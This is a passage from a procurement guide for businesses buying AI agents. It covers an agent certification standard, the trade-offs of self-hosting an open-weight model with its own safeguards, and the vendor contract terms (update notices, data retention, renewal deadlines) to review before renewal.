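At least one certification standard, AIUC-1, is specific to agents. The AI Underwriting Company created it and links certification to the insurance it sells for agents. This could encourage careful testing, since an insurer loses money if it certifies unreliable products. But the company also profits from selling certificates and policies, and two people from the company co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. A buyer should ask which version and settings the certificate covers, because a product tested with human approval could behave quite differently without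 it.

### Buying an open-weight model

The wholesaler could avoid some of these contract problems by running an open-weight model itself, but it would then have to do much of the vendor's work. The agencies give separate advice to developers, vendors and operators of agents, and a company that builds its own harness around a downloaded model takes on most of the work of all three. It needs filters for planted instructions, a sandbox, a way to review risky actions, logs that the agent can't change, and people to maintain these protections as attacks change.

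Some safeguards are available ready-made. HubSpot, for example, uses PurpleLlama, Meta's set of open safety tools, as a protective layer in Breeze. But installing a filter doesn't show that it works with the company's own tools. If the agent causes damage, there may also be nobody to claim compensation from, because open licences usually provide software without a warranty.

In return, the company controls when the model changes, so test results stay valid for longer. It can also keep full records of the model's reasoning and keep its data on its own servers. This can be a good choice for a bank with a security team, but it is probably a bad one for the wholesaler.

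A middle option is to buy an agent from a vendor that runs an open-weight model for the customer. The buyer needs to ask which safeguards the vendor added, because the model developer's system card may describe protections that the vendor left out. Nine of the agents in the Index let customers switch between models from different providers, and the agent needs a new trial after each switch.

### What changes before renewal

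By the end of the first year, the wholesaler may have a different product from the one it tested. Anthropic can change its terms with 30 days' notice, and it emails customers when it does. OpenAI agrees to notify customers when an update materially reduces what a service can do. The customer then has five business days from the notice to decide whether to leave. If OpenAI materially weakens its overall security, the five days start from the update.

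An update that lets an agent do more without asking doesn't obviously reduce what the service can do, so these clauses may not require the vendor to warn customers when it changes who approves an agent's actions, as Anthropic did when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Privacy terms can also change with the model. Anthropic may keep and review customers' data for models it designates as "Covered Models", even if it had promised a customer not to retain any.

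OpenAI's customers have to give notice at least 30 days before a new term if they don't want to renew, so the wholesaler should start its review about three months ahead. It can request the latest audit report, which OpenAI provides once a year, and repeat its original trial on the agent's current version and default settings. It should also use the logs to check which of its permissions the agent has used. If the agent has had write access to the ledger all year but has only read from it, the wholesaler can remove write access without waiting for the vendor.
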